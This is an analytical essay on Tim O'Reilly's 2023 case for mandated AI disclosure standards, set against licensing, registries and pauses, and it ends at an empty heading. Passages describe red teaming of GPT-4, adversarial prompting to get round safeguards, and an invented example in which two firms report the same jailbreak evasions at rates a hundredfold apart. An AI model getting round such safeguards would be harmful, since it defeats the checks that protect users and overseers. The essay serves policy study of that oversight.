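# Tim O'Reilly's 2023 case for AI disclosure standards before licensing or pauses

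## What O'Reilly argued in April 2023

Tim O'Reilly's 2023 essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* argues that governments should begin regulating artificial intelligence with mandated disclosure, a legal duty to report specified information to the public or to a regulator. O'Reilly wanted AI companies to report how they measure and control their systems, in a standard form that outsiders could compare and auditors could check, much as listed companies report their finances. He wanted governments to require this before trying to prevent each harm that people could imagine.

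O'Reilly founded and runs O'Reilly Media, an American publisher of technical books and online courses. The Rockefeller Foundation credits him with popularising the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". In December 2021 he called on large technology companies to report how they make money from data and which operational metrics guide their decisions, as he notes in *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, an archive of his own writing. In his 2023 essay, he extended that demand to AI.

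### What prompted the essay

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by mid-April 2023 it had more than 100 million monthly users, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Alarm quickly followed, most famously in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March calling on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. O'Reilly presents a second letter, by current and former leaders of the AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society), as a response to the first. Its nineteen signatories describe the benefits of AI alongside its risks, and ask companies to be transparent about their technology and to share information about their safety work. They never mention a pause. The pause letter's signatories also wanted AI audits and certification, so the two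 groups agreed more on disclosure than the quarrel over a pause would suggest.

Governments were also acting. On 29 March, the UK government published *AI regulation*, a white paper setting out what it called a "pro-innovation" approach. In the United States, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer (O'Reilly's essay mistakenly calls him "Minority Leader") announced a legislative framework on 13 April (dated in Arnold & Porter's *AI … Is Here To Stay*, 2023). According to the Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, the framework would require companies to let independent experts test AI products before each release or update and to let users see the results. O'Reilly expected the EU to follow, but the European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament's negotiating position on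 the artificial intelligence act* (2023).

A US Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also made the comparison with accounting. Three days before O'Reilly's essay came out, it asked the public how policy could support AI audits. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) compares such audits to the financial audits that give people confidence in a company's accounts. O'Reilly's more distinctive claim was that the content of the reports should come from the measures AI companies already use in-house.

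O'Reilly's own archive dates the essay to 14 April 2023, but the copy on O'Reilly Radar, his company's website for commentary, is dated 15 June. The April date is right, or very nearly so, because Stephen Arnold quoted the essay at length on 20 April in ArnoldIT's *AI Legislation* (2023), a sceptical reply that pointed to past failures of self-regulation. O'Reilly published another Radar essay on 15 June, which may explain the later date.

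### Five policy tools and the model of company accounts

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, identify disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as the dominant proposals for AI regulation in the United States. These four and the proposed pause differ most in whether they let anyone stop a company from going ahead.

| Tool | What it involves | Must the company stop or wait? |
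|---|---|---|
| Mandated disclosure | A legal duty to report specified information to the public or to a regulator | No |
| Audit | A check by an independent party on whether a company's reports are accurate or its practices meet a standard | Not by itself |
| Registration | A duty to tell the government that a model exists and supply basic facts about it, with no test of safety | Only until it has filed, if the law bans unregistered models |
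| Licensing | A rule that forbids an activity until an authority approves it, with power to refuse or withdraw approval | Yes, until approval |
| Pause | A halt, voluntary or compulsory, to the training or release of some AI systems | Yes, for a period |

Disclosure and registration overlap. Guha and colleagues distinguish them by audience, with disclosure rules typically informing the public and registration informing the government. O'Reilly wanted companies to report to both.

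He also wanted companies to follow a shared disclosure standard, not just a duty to report. Such a standard sets what companies report, how they measure it and in what form, so that readers can compare reports. In American finance, that standard is the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body, writes GAAP. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, requires public companies to file financial reports that follow GAAP and enforces that requirement. Each company hires an auditing firm to review its reports and attest to their accuracy.

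### The argument in five steps

O'Reilly does not number his premises, but they run in a clear order.

1. Alignment needs measured goals. Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. O'Reilly asks whose values those should be, since idealists, shareholders and criminals would each choose differently, and he does not pretend to settle it. His claim is that whoever sets the goal must also design measures of it and report the results, because otherwise nobody can tell how far a system has met it. He adds an assumption about the systems of 2023: they do what their makers tell them, and the makers improve the training when results disappoint. The public therefore needs to know what the makers are telling them.

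2. Published AI principles are too vague to compare. Dozens of organisations had issued principles such as "Avoid unfair bias". These leave out the particulars, such as when a company collects faces from surveillance cameras, or what it does on finding that its software is less accurate for some skin colours. More specific information reached the public haphazardly, through research papers, earnings calls and whistleblowers. O'Reilly asks the reader to imagine accounting rules that told companies to reflect their "true financial condition" and never specified what that meant.

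3. Companies already hold the methods and the numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In red teaming, testers attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to do this for its GPT-4 model, and one of them, Heather Frase of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether the model could help criminals. Companies also run output filters, which check or change an answer before the user sees it, and they harden their systems against adversarial prompting, meaning requests that users word so as to get round the controls. Alongside all this they collect large amounts of data on how people use their products. Regulators could see little of how well any of it worked.

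4. Outsiders who lack this detail will write bad rules. Language models "hallucinate" when they produce fluent statements that are false. O'Reilly borrows the word for regulators and advocacy groups, who in his view risk filling the gaps in their knowledge with plausible but impractical ideas.

5. Regulators should therefore start with existing practice. They should formalise the measurement and control methods that AI developers already use, and require detailed disclosure of them. The developers would work together on a common set of operating metrics, the figures a company uses internally to run, monitor and correct its product. They would report these regularly and update them as practice improved.

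The title rests on the fourth step, but O'Reilly gives no example to support it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, offer one from later that year. A framework from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley referred to watermarking, which means building a detectable signal into an AI system's output, but this may not yet have been feasible for text. Better knowledge of what developers could do would have helped here, which gives O'Reilly some support. But one awkward clause in a draft framework is far from enough to show that rules written without company data generally fail.

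The third step assumes that the figures a company collects for its own purposes are roughly the ones the public needs. O'Reilly lists techniques but names no specific metric and gives no sample of a report's contents. He came closer to naming one in an August 2023 piece for the Rockefeller Foundation, where he suggested that a company could report how many people use its AI "to do bad things" as easily as any other usage statistic. He also argued there that standard reports would let outsiders see what companies do not measure. This partly answers the concern, since a gap is easier to notice in a standard report than in a press release, but someone outside the company would still have to decide which gaps matter.

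It helps O'Reilly's proposal that his operating metrics describe only institutions and systems, so a company would not have to explain individual answers. Guha and colleagues divide AI disclosures into those about an institution's practices, those about a particular system, and those about a single prediction, such as the reasons for one decision. They warn that requiring disclosures about single predictions could be prohibitively costly when a system makes millions of them a day.

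In another respect, O'Reilly asks for more than disclosure. Once best practices emerge, he wants regulators to "formalize and require them". A company that began by reporting how it tests its models might later be legally required to test them in a particular way. Developers would have a large say in the required method because the first metrics would be theirs. O'Reilly defends letting practice come before regulation by pointing out that merchants kept accounts for their own use long before any government required it.

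### The institutions he proposed

O'Reilly wanted an AI counterpart for each part of the financial system. An independent standards body would oversee what he playfully called the "Generally Accepted AI Principles". Regulators equivalent to the SEC and to ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, would enforce them. Auditors would have the power to "dig in" and make sure companies were disclosing accurately. He did not say whether the regulators should be new agencies, who would pay the auditors, or what the penalty for a false report would be. He also did not say how a standards body meant to be independent would treat metrics the industry had drafted for itself.

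Quarterly and annual reports are slow, so O'Reilly took up a suggestion from Frase, the GPT-4 tester, for a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the systems for reporting cyber security problems or consumer fraud. He also wanted faster information exchange, modeled on anti-spam systems.

The other idea was testing by an outside laboratory, which he thought "might also be worthwhile". His precedent was Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit body that certifies electrical devices and fire safety. The law does not require its certificate, but many manufacturers seek one because consumers trust it. A laboratory examines the product or practice itself, whereas an auditor in O'Reilly's scheme checks whether a company's report is true, so a company that accurately reported poor results would pass. The part of his scheme closest to a safety test would therefore be voluntary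 at first, while Schumer's framework would have required independent testing before release.

Financial disclosure rules generally apply only to publicly traded companies, but O'Reilly thought AI disclosure rules would probably have to reach "much smaller companies as well". A rule limited to publicly traded companies would have missed OpenAI, which was then private. He set no size threshold and did not discuss what regular reporting would cost a small firm.

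### Where rules may have to run ahead of practice

O'Reilly did not think existing practice was always a good enough guide. Some systems and uses are riskier than others, he wrote, citing national security as an example. He was especially concerned about small language models that run on a laptop. Once people have copied such a model widely, nobody can recall it, and the technology may spread beyond control while it is still poorly understood. The danger he described has little to do with how powerful the model is. He compared releasing one to what Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calls a "one way door", a decision that is very hard to undo. Such decisions, he argued, need deeper thought and may need "regulation from without that runs ahead of existing industry practices".

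Starting with disclosure makes sense when a regulator can learn from a mistake and correct it. O'Reilly concedes that this learning comes too late when the mistake is permanent, which is a substantial exception to his argument. But he offers no test for distinguishing an irreversible step from an ordinary product launch. A reader who believes that the most capable models also pose irreversible risks could accept his exception and still reject disclosure as the starting point.

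He makes a second concession, about harms to society. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford who reviewed a draft, pointed out that a system recommending whether to release a defendant on bail affects not just the judge who uses it but also the accused, past and potential victims, and a society that lives with mass incarceration. O'Reilly also cites Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, for the view that such harms call for longer and broader measurement than companies usually carry out, which implies that a company's operating metrics would miss them. O'Reilly replies that these harms are usually hard to foresee anyway, and asks whether an "assembly line pause" in 1908 would have helped anyone foresee the effects of mass production. Given so much uncertainty, he prefers transparency and institutions for accountability to trying to "head off every imagined particular harm".

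The pause is the only rival proposal that O'Reilly argues against by name. He never discusses licensing in the essay. The contrast between disclosure and licensing comes from the debate that followed, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 to create an agency that would license the development of advanced AI. O'Reilly's case for starting with disclosure does imply that a general licensing system should wait, since an authority cannot sensibly grant or refuse approval without knowing what good practice looks like. But he did not draw that conclusion himself, and his exception for one-way decisions leaves room for licences in the cases that worried him most.

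## Whether AI can be reported on like company accounts

O'Reilly's 2023 essay gave the history of accounting in a few sentences, most of them about medieval merchants. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) covers the rest of that history, which makes it easier to see how much of the system came from business practice and how much from law.

### What merchants, accountants and Congress each contributed

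The merchants' methods had developed over centuries, but by the 1920s American companies were selling shares to the public in what O'Reilly calls a "wild west" of financial misrepresentation. After the stock market crash of 1929, a private professional body, the American Institute of Accountants, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" and began standardising methods that businesses already used.

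Through the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to register, and to report their finances truthfully, regularly and in a standard format. As O'Reilly tells it, the acts left the details to the accountants. Professional bodies refined the rules over the following decades, until FASB took over in 1973. Once the law had made standard reports common, banks began asking for them before lending, and buyers began asking for them before buying a business.

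Accounting methods came from business practice, but the law made companies publish the results in comparable form. This history supports O'Reilly's advice to begin with measures that companies already use. It gives less support to his suggestion that good reporting develops without outside pressure. Merchants kept good private books without such pressure, but investors got comparable public accounts only after a stock market crash and two federal statutes.

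The slow development of accounting standards is also a problem for a proposal that presents disclosure as an immediate step. Accountants in 1934 could draw on centuries of shared practice, and the profession still took almost forty years to establish FASB. AI developers also have no common unit comparable to money in accounting. *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025), a post from the AI Disclosures Project, a research group that O'Reilly co-directs, likens AI reporting to accounting just before the crash, with each company following slightly different rules.

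### When disclosure works

Securities disclosure also has support that AI disclosure might lack. Guha and colleagues point out that shareholders with money can sue over a false statement or an omission. Analysts read the filings and their judgements affect the share price, so ordinary investors can benefit without reading anything. Investors who dislike what they learn can sell. The evidence on how much such support matters is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), who found that the benefits of mandatory international accounting standards were concentrated where governments had strengthened enforcement at the same time. But they also cite Honigsberg (2019), who found that disclosure by hedge funds, which have sophisticated clients, brought benefits without enforcement by a regulator.

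From the wider research on disclosure, Guha and colleagues take three criteria for success.

- **Understandable.** Jargon and excessive detail overwhelm readers, who can compare two reports only if both use the same terms and layout. People also learn to ignore warnings that appear everywhere, such as the cookie notices on European websites. Where the material has to be technical, an expert can interpret it, as a doctor might explain the risks of a diagnostic program to a patient.
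- **Actionable.** The reader must have a choice that the information could change. Fuel economy matters to someone choosing between two minivans, and much less to someone choosing between a minivan and a two-seater. With AI, the main choices are which system to buy and whether to follow its recommendation in a particular case. Guha and colleagues think test results help more with both than facts about how the developer built the system.
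- **Verifiable.** Somebody must be able to check the information. American food labels look very transparent, but regulators gave up random sampling of food products. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

A shared standard would make AI reports easier to understand, and O'Reilly's auditors could verify them, but only some readers could act on them. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could use the reports much as an investor uses company accounts to choose between two shares, whereas a defendant awaiting a bail decision cannot choose which program the court uses.

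The US government's attempt to list its own uses of AI shows how hard even a simple disclosure can be. An early survey took some thirty Stanford students more than a year, because officials across hundreds of agencies had very different ideas of what AI was. A 2020 executive order later required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at best half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to classify its facial scanning of travellers as AI, and added it only after academics pointed out the omission.

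These agencies had no product to sell and were reporting only what they used, not how well it worked. A company that develops AI models would at least know that its product counts as AI, so definition should be less of a problem. Still, the inventories are evidence against the idea that disclosure is quick and cheap to introduce. They also support O'Reilly's view that a duty to report is not enough without a standard that defines the terms.

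### The same evasions, two different rates

By April 2025, O'Reilly was saying that companies' reports should include their total spending on AI safety, the number and nature of attempts to evade their safeguards, and how often those attempts succeed. He thought this information would be worth more than any disclosure of what a model can do.

Firms with identical results could report different evasion rates if the law requires them to publish a rate but does not say how to calculate it. Suppose two firms each run a chatbot that receives 1,000,000 prompts in a month. At each firm, the filters flag 10,000 prompts as attempts to evade the safeguards, and 200 of those attempts succeed. One firm could divide the successful attempts by the flagged attempts and report 2%, while the other could divide them by all prompts and report 0.02%.

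| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful evasions | 200 | 200 |
| What the firm divides by | 10,000 flagged attempts | 1,000,000 prompts |
| Published rate | 2% | 0.02% |

Firm B looks a hundred times better, although the two firms behave identically. Neither has published a false figure, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would pass both.

A disclosure standard could require both firms to divide by flagged attempts, but the resulting rates could still mislead. If Firm A made its filters more sensitive and they flagged another 10,000 harmless prompts, its rate would fall to 1% with no gain in safety. If it instead reviewed its original 10,000 flagged attempts more carefully and found that another 200 had succeeded, its rate would rise to 4%, and it would look worse for having been more careful. A merchant can check the ledger against the cash in the till, but a developer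 has no similar check for evasions that nobody noticed. A useful standard would therefore have to specify how thoroughly a company must look for evasions as well as how it calculates the rate, and auditors would need access to the underlying records.

### Arnold's objection that self-regulation fails

In his ArnoldIT reply of April 2023, Stephen Arnold gave four examples of the results of self-regulation, though he did little to develop them. One was a report on the oversight of American auditors, from which he concluded that "Self regulation has failed". Another was the $1.1 billion in penalties that the SEC had obtained from 16 Wall Street firms for breaking record-keeping rules. He also cited the cryptocurrency industry's talk of regulating itself, which looked unconvincing after the exchange FTX collapsed, and the ethics of firms run on the model of the consultancy McKinsey.

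The objection only partly fits O'Reilly's plan, which goes well beyond self-regulation by including compulsory reports, a regulator and outside auditors. The Wall Street penalties arguably help his case, since they show a regulator punishing firms that broke a mandatory rule. The auditing example is harder for him to answer, because his plan relies heavily on auditors and he never explained how they would stay independent of the companies they checked. Developers would draft the first set of metrics, so they could also choose ones that make them look good.

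Arnold himself drew the much broader conclusion that no regulation, by government or industry, would restrain companies with so much money at stake. If he is right, licences and pauses would fail too, so his argument is no reason to prefer them to disclosure.

### How O'Reilly revised the plan

O'Reilly's first revision came in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that made developers of large models report the results of their red teaming. O'Reilly (2023), in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, welcomed the principle but wanted companies to disclose much more:

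- the sources of their training data
- their operating metrics, including which uses they forbid and how they enforce the ban
- whether they train models on what users type
- how they handle complaints
- how well they have dealt with the risks that red teams found, reported continuously
- their energy use and other environmental effects

O'Reilly suggested that an existing government standards body, or a non-profit like FASB, should oversee the eventual list. After reading the order in full, he became far less positive. The reporting requirement covered only models trained with far more computing power than any model had used at the time, so he expected it to have no effect on services such as ChatGPT.

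O'Reilly wanted the companies' own metrics, not a "random grab-bag" of measures from outsiders. Yet the public wants to know about several items on his list, such as complaints and energy use, whether or not managers track them. Training data is a more doubtful case. He implied that a model trained on the full body of professional medical knowledge would give better advice than one trained on whatever is on the internet. Guha and colleagues mention Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific papers and that still produced false science. O'Reilly also wanted this information because companies had trained models on pirated books, and that reason does not depend on how the models behave.

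The Social Science Research Council's *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (July 2024) announced a research programme, led by O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, to develop best practices for what companies disclose about their AI models. In an early essay for the project, O'Reilly wrote that it was too soon to set disclosure standards and that the project would first collect examples of good practice from leading AI companies. He also argued for registering AI systems, which he thought would give regulators a foundation without tying them to premature rules.

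When the project republished that essay in August 2025, it admitted in a new foreword that it had struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology and that "we didn't get very far initially". That difficulty bears on the 2023 essay's assumption that developers could agree on a common set of metrics. The experience of one small research group, with no power to make companies disclose information, doesn't settle whether they can, but nothing in its first year suggests that a standard was close.

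By then the AI Disclosures Project had moved towards telemetry and protocols. Telemetry is data that software automatically records about its own operation, such as logs of requests and errors. Companies already watch it on internal dashboards, and the project proposed that regulators and auditors use it too. Protocols are shared rules that let separate programs exchange information, like those behind email and the web. The project argues that every protocol is also a system of disclosures, because each machine has to present certain facts in an agreed form before another can respond. If AI systems are going to work with one another, their protocols could carry the disclosures, so nobody would have to add them afterwards in a report.

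Telemetry would help an auditor check the 200 evasions in the invented example, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an evasion and what to divide the total by. The difficulty with protocols is incentives. A browser that doesn't follow the web's protocols cannot load the page, so its maker has a strong reason to follow them. A company that presents its failures in a flattering way faces no such penalty unless a regulator or a court imposes one.

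### The proposal to use SEC filings

In October 2025, the project's *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding AI to the reports that public companies already file. The proposed threshold for disclosure is materiality. Under a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important when deciding whether to invest.

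Strauss and colleagues base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for announcing significant events. The company must also describe how it manages cyber risks each year in its annual report, Form 10-K. Strauss and colleagues want a matching AI item on each form, with SEC guidance on what counts as material and enforcement against misleading claims. A company would have to disclose AI-related events that affect its business, such as a model mispricing loans, an outage interrupting a service, or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends.

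These duties would not have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both still private in October 2025. Strauss and colleagues therefore wanted to reverse parts of the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the threshold at which a company must register from 500 shareholders to 2,000. Under the act, an investment vehicle also counts as one shareholder, however many people have invested in it. Even with this change, the proposal is narrower than O'Reilly's 2023 plan.

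Materiality has an advantage after the project's trouble with a standard language, because courts, companies and investors already know the term. Its drawback is that it measures importance to investors. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) accept part of this limit in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, saying that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. The limit also affects more ordinary harms. The longer paper lists "jailbreak rates", meaning how often users get round a model's safeguards, among the figures that might prompt a company to consider filing a report. A change in the rate would not be material by itself. If the 200 evasions in the invented example hurt people outside the firm but did not threaten its business, investors and the public might never hear of them.

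### What companies already report about AI risk

Public companies already have to report material risks, so their filings give some idea of what required disclosure produces. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to judge the tone of the 7,440 with enough text. The model rated 66.6% positive and 18.4% negative. Strauss and colleagues read this as a sign that companies avoid bad news, but companies also use the form to announce deals and results. Measuring how much bad news is missing would require a comparison with filings on other subjects.

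Annual reports are more informative here because they have a section for risks. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 American companies for AI keywords. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies closely. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and much of the language was generic. They found nothing on job losses, environmental harm or dangerous AI capabilities. Large technology companies tended to attribute harms to misuse by others and seldom to their own systems.

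British reports show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk grew from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what the researchers rated as substantive disclosure, which describes how a risk arises and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The line between moderate and substantive disclosure is a matter of judgement, and only one person labelled the passages used to check the model. Even so, some misclassification would hardly affect the wide gap between 41.2% and 4.3%.

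Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents, not only annual reports, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. Among the largest 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers found no correlation between how severe 272 AI risk experts judged a risk to be and how many companies mentioned it. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

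Companies wrote all these documents without a detailed standard for AI, so the results do not show that O'Reilly's 2023 plan would fail. If anything, they support his complaint about vague principles, since a general duty to report material risks has mostly produced general statements. They give less support to the SEC proposal, which keeps materiality as the threshold and would depend on new guidance to make companies more specific. That could take time, since the SEC issued its first cybersecurity guidance in 2011 and its rule twelve years later.

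Climate reporting is a more hopeful comparison. Saeri and colleagues cite Downar and colleagues (2021), who found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. However, AI risk has no standard unit like the one used to measure emissions.

Some things would remain hidden even in much better filings. An outsider cannot tell from a report how well a company manages a risk, because the company may manage it well and say nothing, or describe it at length and do little about it. Reports also rarely mention actual harm. Jaworski and Sutton's model flagged possible accounts of past AI incidents in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read those passages, they found that only four of the reports described real incidents. They attribute this mainly to where companies report incidents,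 and recommend looking instead at incident databases, court filings and regulators' records.

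## The case for licences and pauses

Under disclosure standards alone, a company could accurately report a dangerous test result, in a form that everyone could compare, and still release the model the same day. The people who called for licences or pauses in 2023 wanted somebody to have the power to prevent that. They were addressing the same question as O'Reilly but not replying to him, and the pause letter appeared three weeks before his essay.

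### What they proposed

The pause letter's signatories wanted every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

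In May, Altman proposed a permanent agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley set out a similar plan that September. As Guha and colleagues describe it, an independent oversight body would license "sophisticated general-purpose" models and models for high-risk uses. To qualify, a company would have to register the model, test it before release, run programmes to manage its risks and data, report incidents and accept audits.

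Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, made the fullest argument for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. They saw three difficulties in regulating such models: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and it is hard to stop a model's abilities from spreading. Where the risk to public safety was severe enough, they suggested requiring a licence for wide release, much as drugs need approval. They thought development might need a licence too, because someone could steal a model before its release, or its developer might use it without ever releasing it widely.

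Their case against relying on disclosure is strongest where harm is permanent. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it up. A regulator who later reads about the danger in a quarterly report can do nothing about the copies already made. O'Reilly accepted this argument for "one way door" decisions but treated them as exceptions, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought the problem was typical of frontier models.

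The pause letter's signatories also objected to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders", but O'Reilly's plan would let those leaders draft the first list of what to measure. Licensing would not automatically solve this, since an agency without its own tests would have to rely on the applicant's. But the agency could at least reject an application that left something out.

Altman, like Anderljung and colleagues, also wanted safety standards and outside scrutiny, so they did not object to disclosure itself. They disagreed with O'Reilly about whether governments should be able to refuse licences before reporting has had time to mature.

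### Would a pause in 1908 have helped?

O'Reilly answered the pause letter by asking what an "assembly line pause" would have revealed in 1908, and whether it would have left the world better or worse off. He gives 1908 as the year the first Model T left Ford's assembly line. Ford's moving assembly line actually dates from 1913, but this does not affect the argument.

This is convincing as an argument about prediction. The car's effects on cities, work and the climate depended on decades of choices by millions of people, and six months of study in Detroit would have revealed few of those effects. A short halt in training would hardly have settled some of the pause letter's questions either. For example, O'Reilly quotes its signatories asking whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones.

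The signatories wanted to use the six months for safety work, which the comparison doesn't address. A closer parallel would be a car manufacturer that stops production because the brakes fail. Its engineers can fix the brakes without predicting the growth of suburbs, but they need a known fault, a way to test the repair and a reason to believe that continuing production would make matters worse.

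The letter was weaker on those practical points. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months but didn't say what conditions would end it, and six months may not have been enough to write and audit protocols for systems that nobody understood well. The pause also required some of the disclosure O'Reilly wanted, because nobody could verify it without knowing which companies were training large models, and in 2023 governments had no register of them.

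O'Reilly assumed that developers could quickly correct their systems, which also made a pause look unnecessary. Whether they still can is an empirical question, and the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 make his assumption much harder to rely on.

### Objections to licensing

A licensing agency needs a standard for granting or refusing a licence. Guha and colleagues compare this with crash tests, which work because engineers know roughly how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so an agency would struggle to decide in advance which tasks the model must do safely. Developers also update their models often, and the agency would have to decide when an update was large enough to need a new licence.

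American medicine shows that licensing AI is possible when the task is narrow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first of them in 1995. It has begun to approve some future changes in advance, so that manufacturers need not reapply for each one. This partly addresses the problem of updates, but it depends on knowing what the device is for. Reviews can also be too slow for AI. The FDA's median review time for standard drug applications was still 10.1 months in 2018, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

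Arvind Narayanan, whom O'Reilly had cited on social harms, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected that capable models would become cheap enough to spread despite any rules, and that trying to stop them would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Guha and colleagues share both worries. They point out that Nvidia responded to American export limits by designing slower chips just below the threshold, and that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 of them.

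On concentration, Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market. That figure covers all research and development, so it is little help in estimating what approval adds. Supporters of licensing can also reply that a company able to pay for frontier training can afford an application. That is true only if the licensing threshold stays high. But smaller models keep gaining abilities that once required much larger ones, and a high threshold would miss them. Lowering it would burden the small developers whom critics want to protect. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes easing this problem by treating computing power as "a screen, not a definition of risk" and adding tests for dangerous abilities and checks on changes after training.

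In April 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". A licence based on such tests might be worse than none if it reassured buyers without making the model safer. The same warning applies to the disclosure reports O'Reilly proposed, though a report does not carry a government's approval.

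Guha and colleagues also doubted that licensing would address the right danger. In one widely reported exercise, chatbots gave MIT students pointers for causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They thought controlling laboratories and materials might do more good. Their objection was reasonable for the models of 2023 but is less persuasive for hacking, which needs no laboratory. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the announcement set off that summer's American measures.

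Guha and colleagues suggest that, before introducing licences, a government could run "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. This would bring the two sides closer, because the regulator would learn what good practice looks like, as O'Reilly wanted, and would be present during the risky work.

### How close a registry can come to a licence

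Three months after his essay, O'Reilly co-wrote a stricter proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). It called for governments to register models with abilities near and slightly above those of GPT-4. The pause letter's signatories had chosen almost the same threshold, but they wanted companies to stop training models beyond it, while the registry would have let companies continue if they registered their models.

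To distinguish a registry from a licence, it helps to ask what a company submits, who may refuse it, by what standard, and with what penalty.

Developers would submit descriptions of a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the model itself or the data files. The government would keep this information confidential, whereas O'Reilly, in his essay, wanted companies to report to the public as well.

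Under the registration scheme that Hadfield and colleagues propose, nobody could refuse a model for being dangerous. They say that registration need not bring any other substantive requirements, and they present it as a foundation for licensing where policymakers later see a need. The government could, however, remove a model from the register if its developer's disclosures were "inadequate or deceptive". Removal would amount to a ban, because they also want to make it unlawful for developers or customers to deploy or use an unregistered model.

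The registry proposal would penalise companies much as a licensing system does, but it would require them only to report honestly. If a company hid a dangerous ability, the government could de-register its model, and every business using the model would have to stop. A company that reported the ability honestly could go ahead unless another law prevented it, because the registry would have to accept the filing.

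A disclosure requirement could still become a licence in practice. Hadfield and colleagues do not define an adequate disclosure, so a strict official could keep asking for more. Guha and colleagues give the example of American pesticide "registration", in which officials weigh a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Disclosure rules may also go unenforced. Sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database, but one study found that almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the rules. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

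*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer version written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, made the intention clearer by ruling out licensing requirements and mandatory safety standards. Developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a fine based on annual turnover. Customers would still have to verify that a model was registered.

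Neither version deals with the danger that most worried O'Reilly in April 2023, which was small models that run on a laptop. Such a model would probably fall below a threshold set near the frontier, so its developer could publish it without reporting anything to the registry.

### Early access and the order against Anthropic

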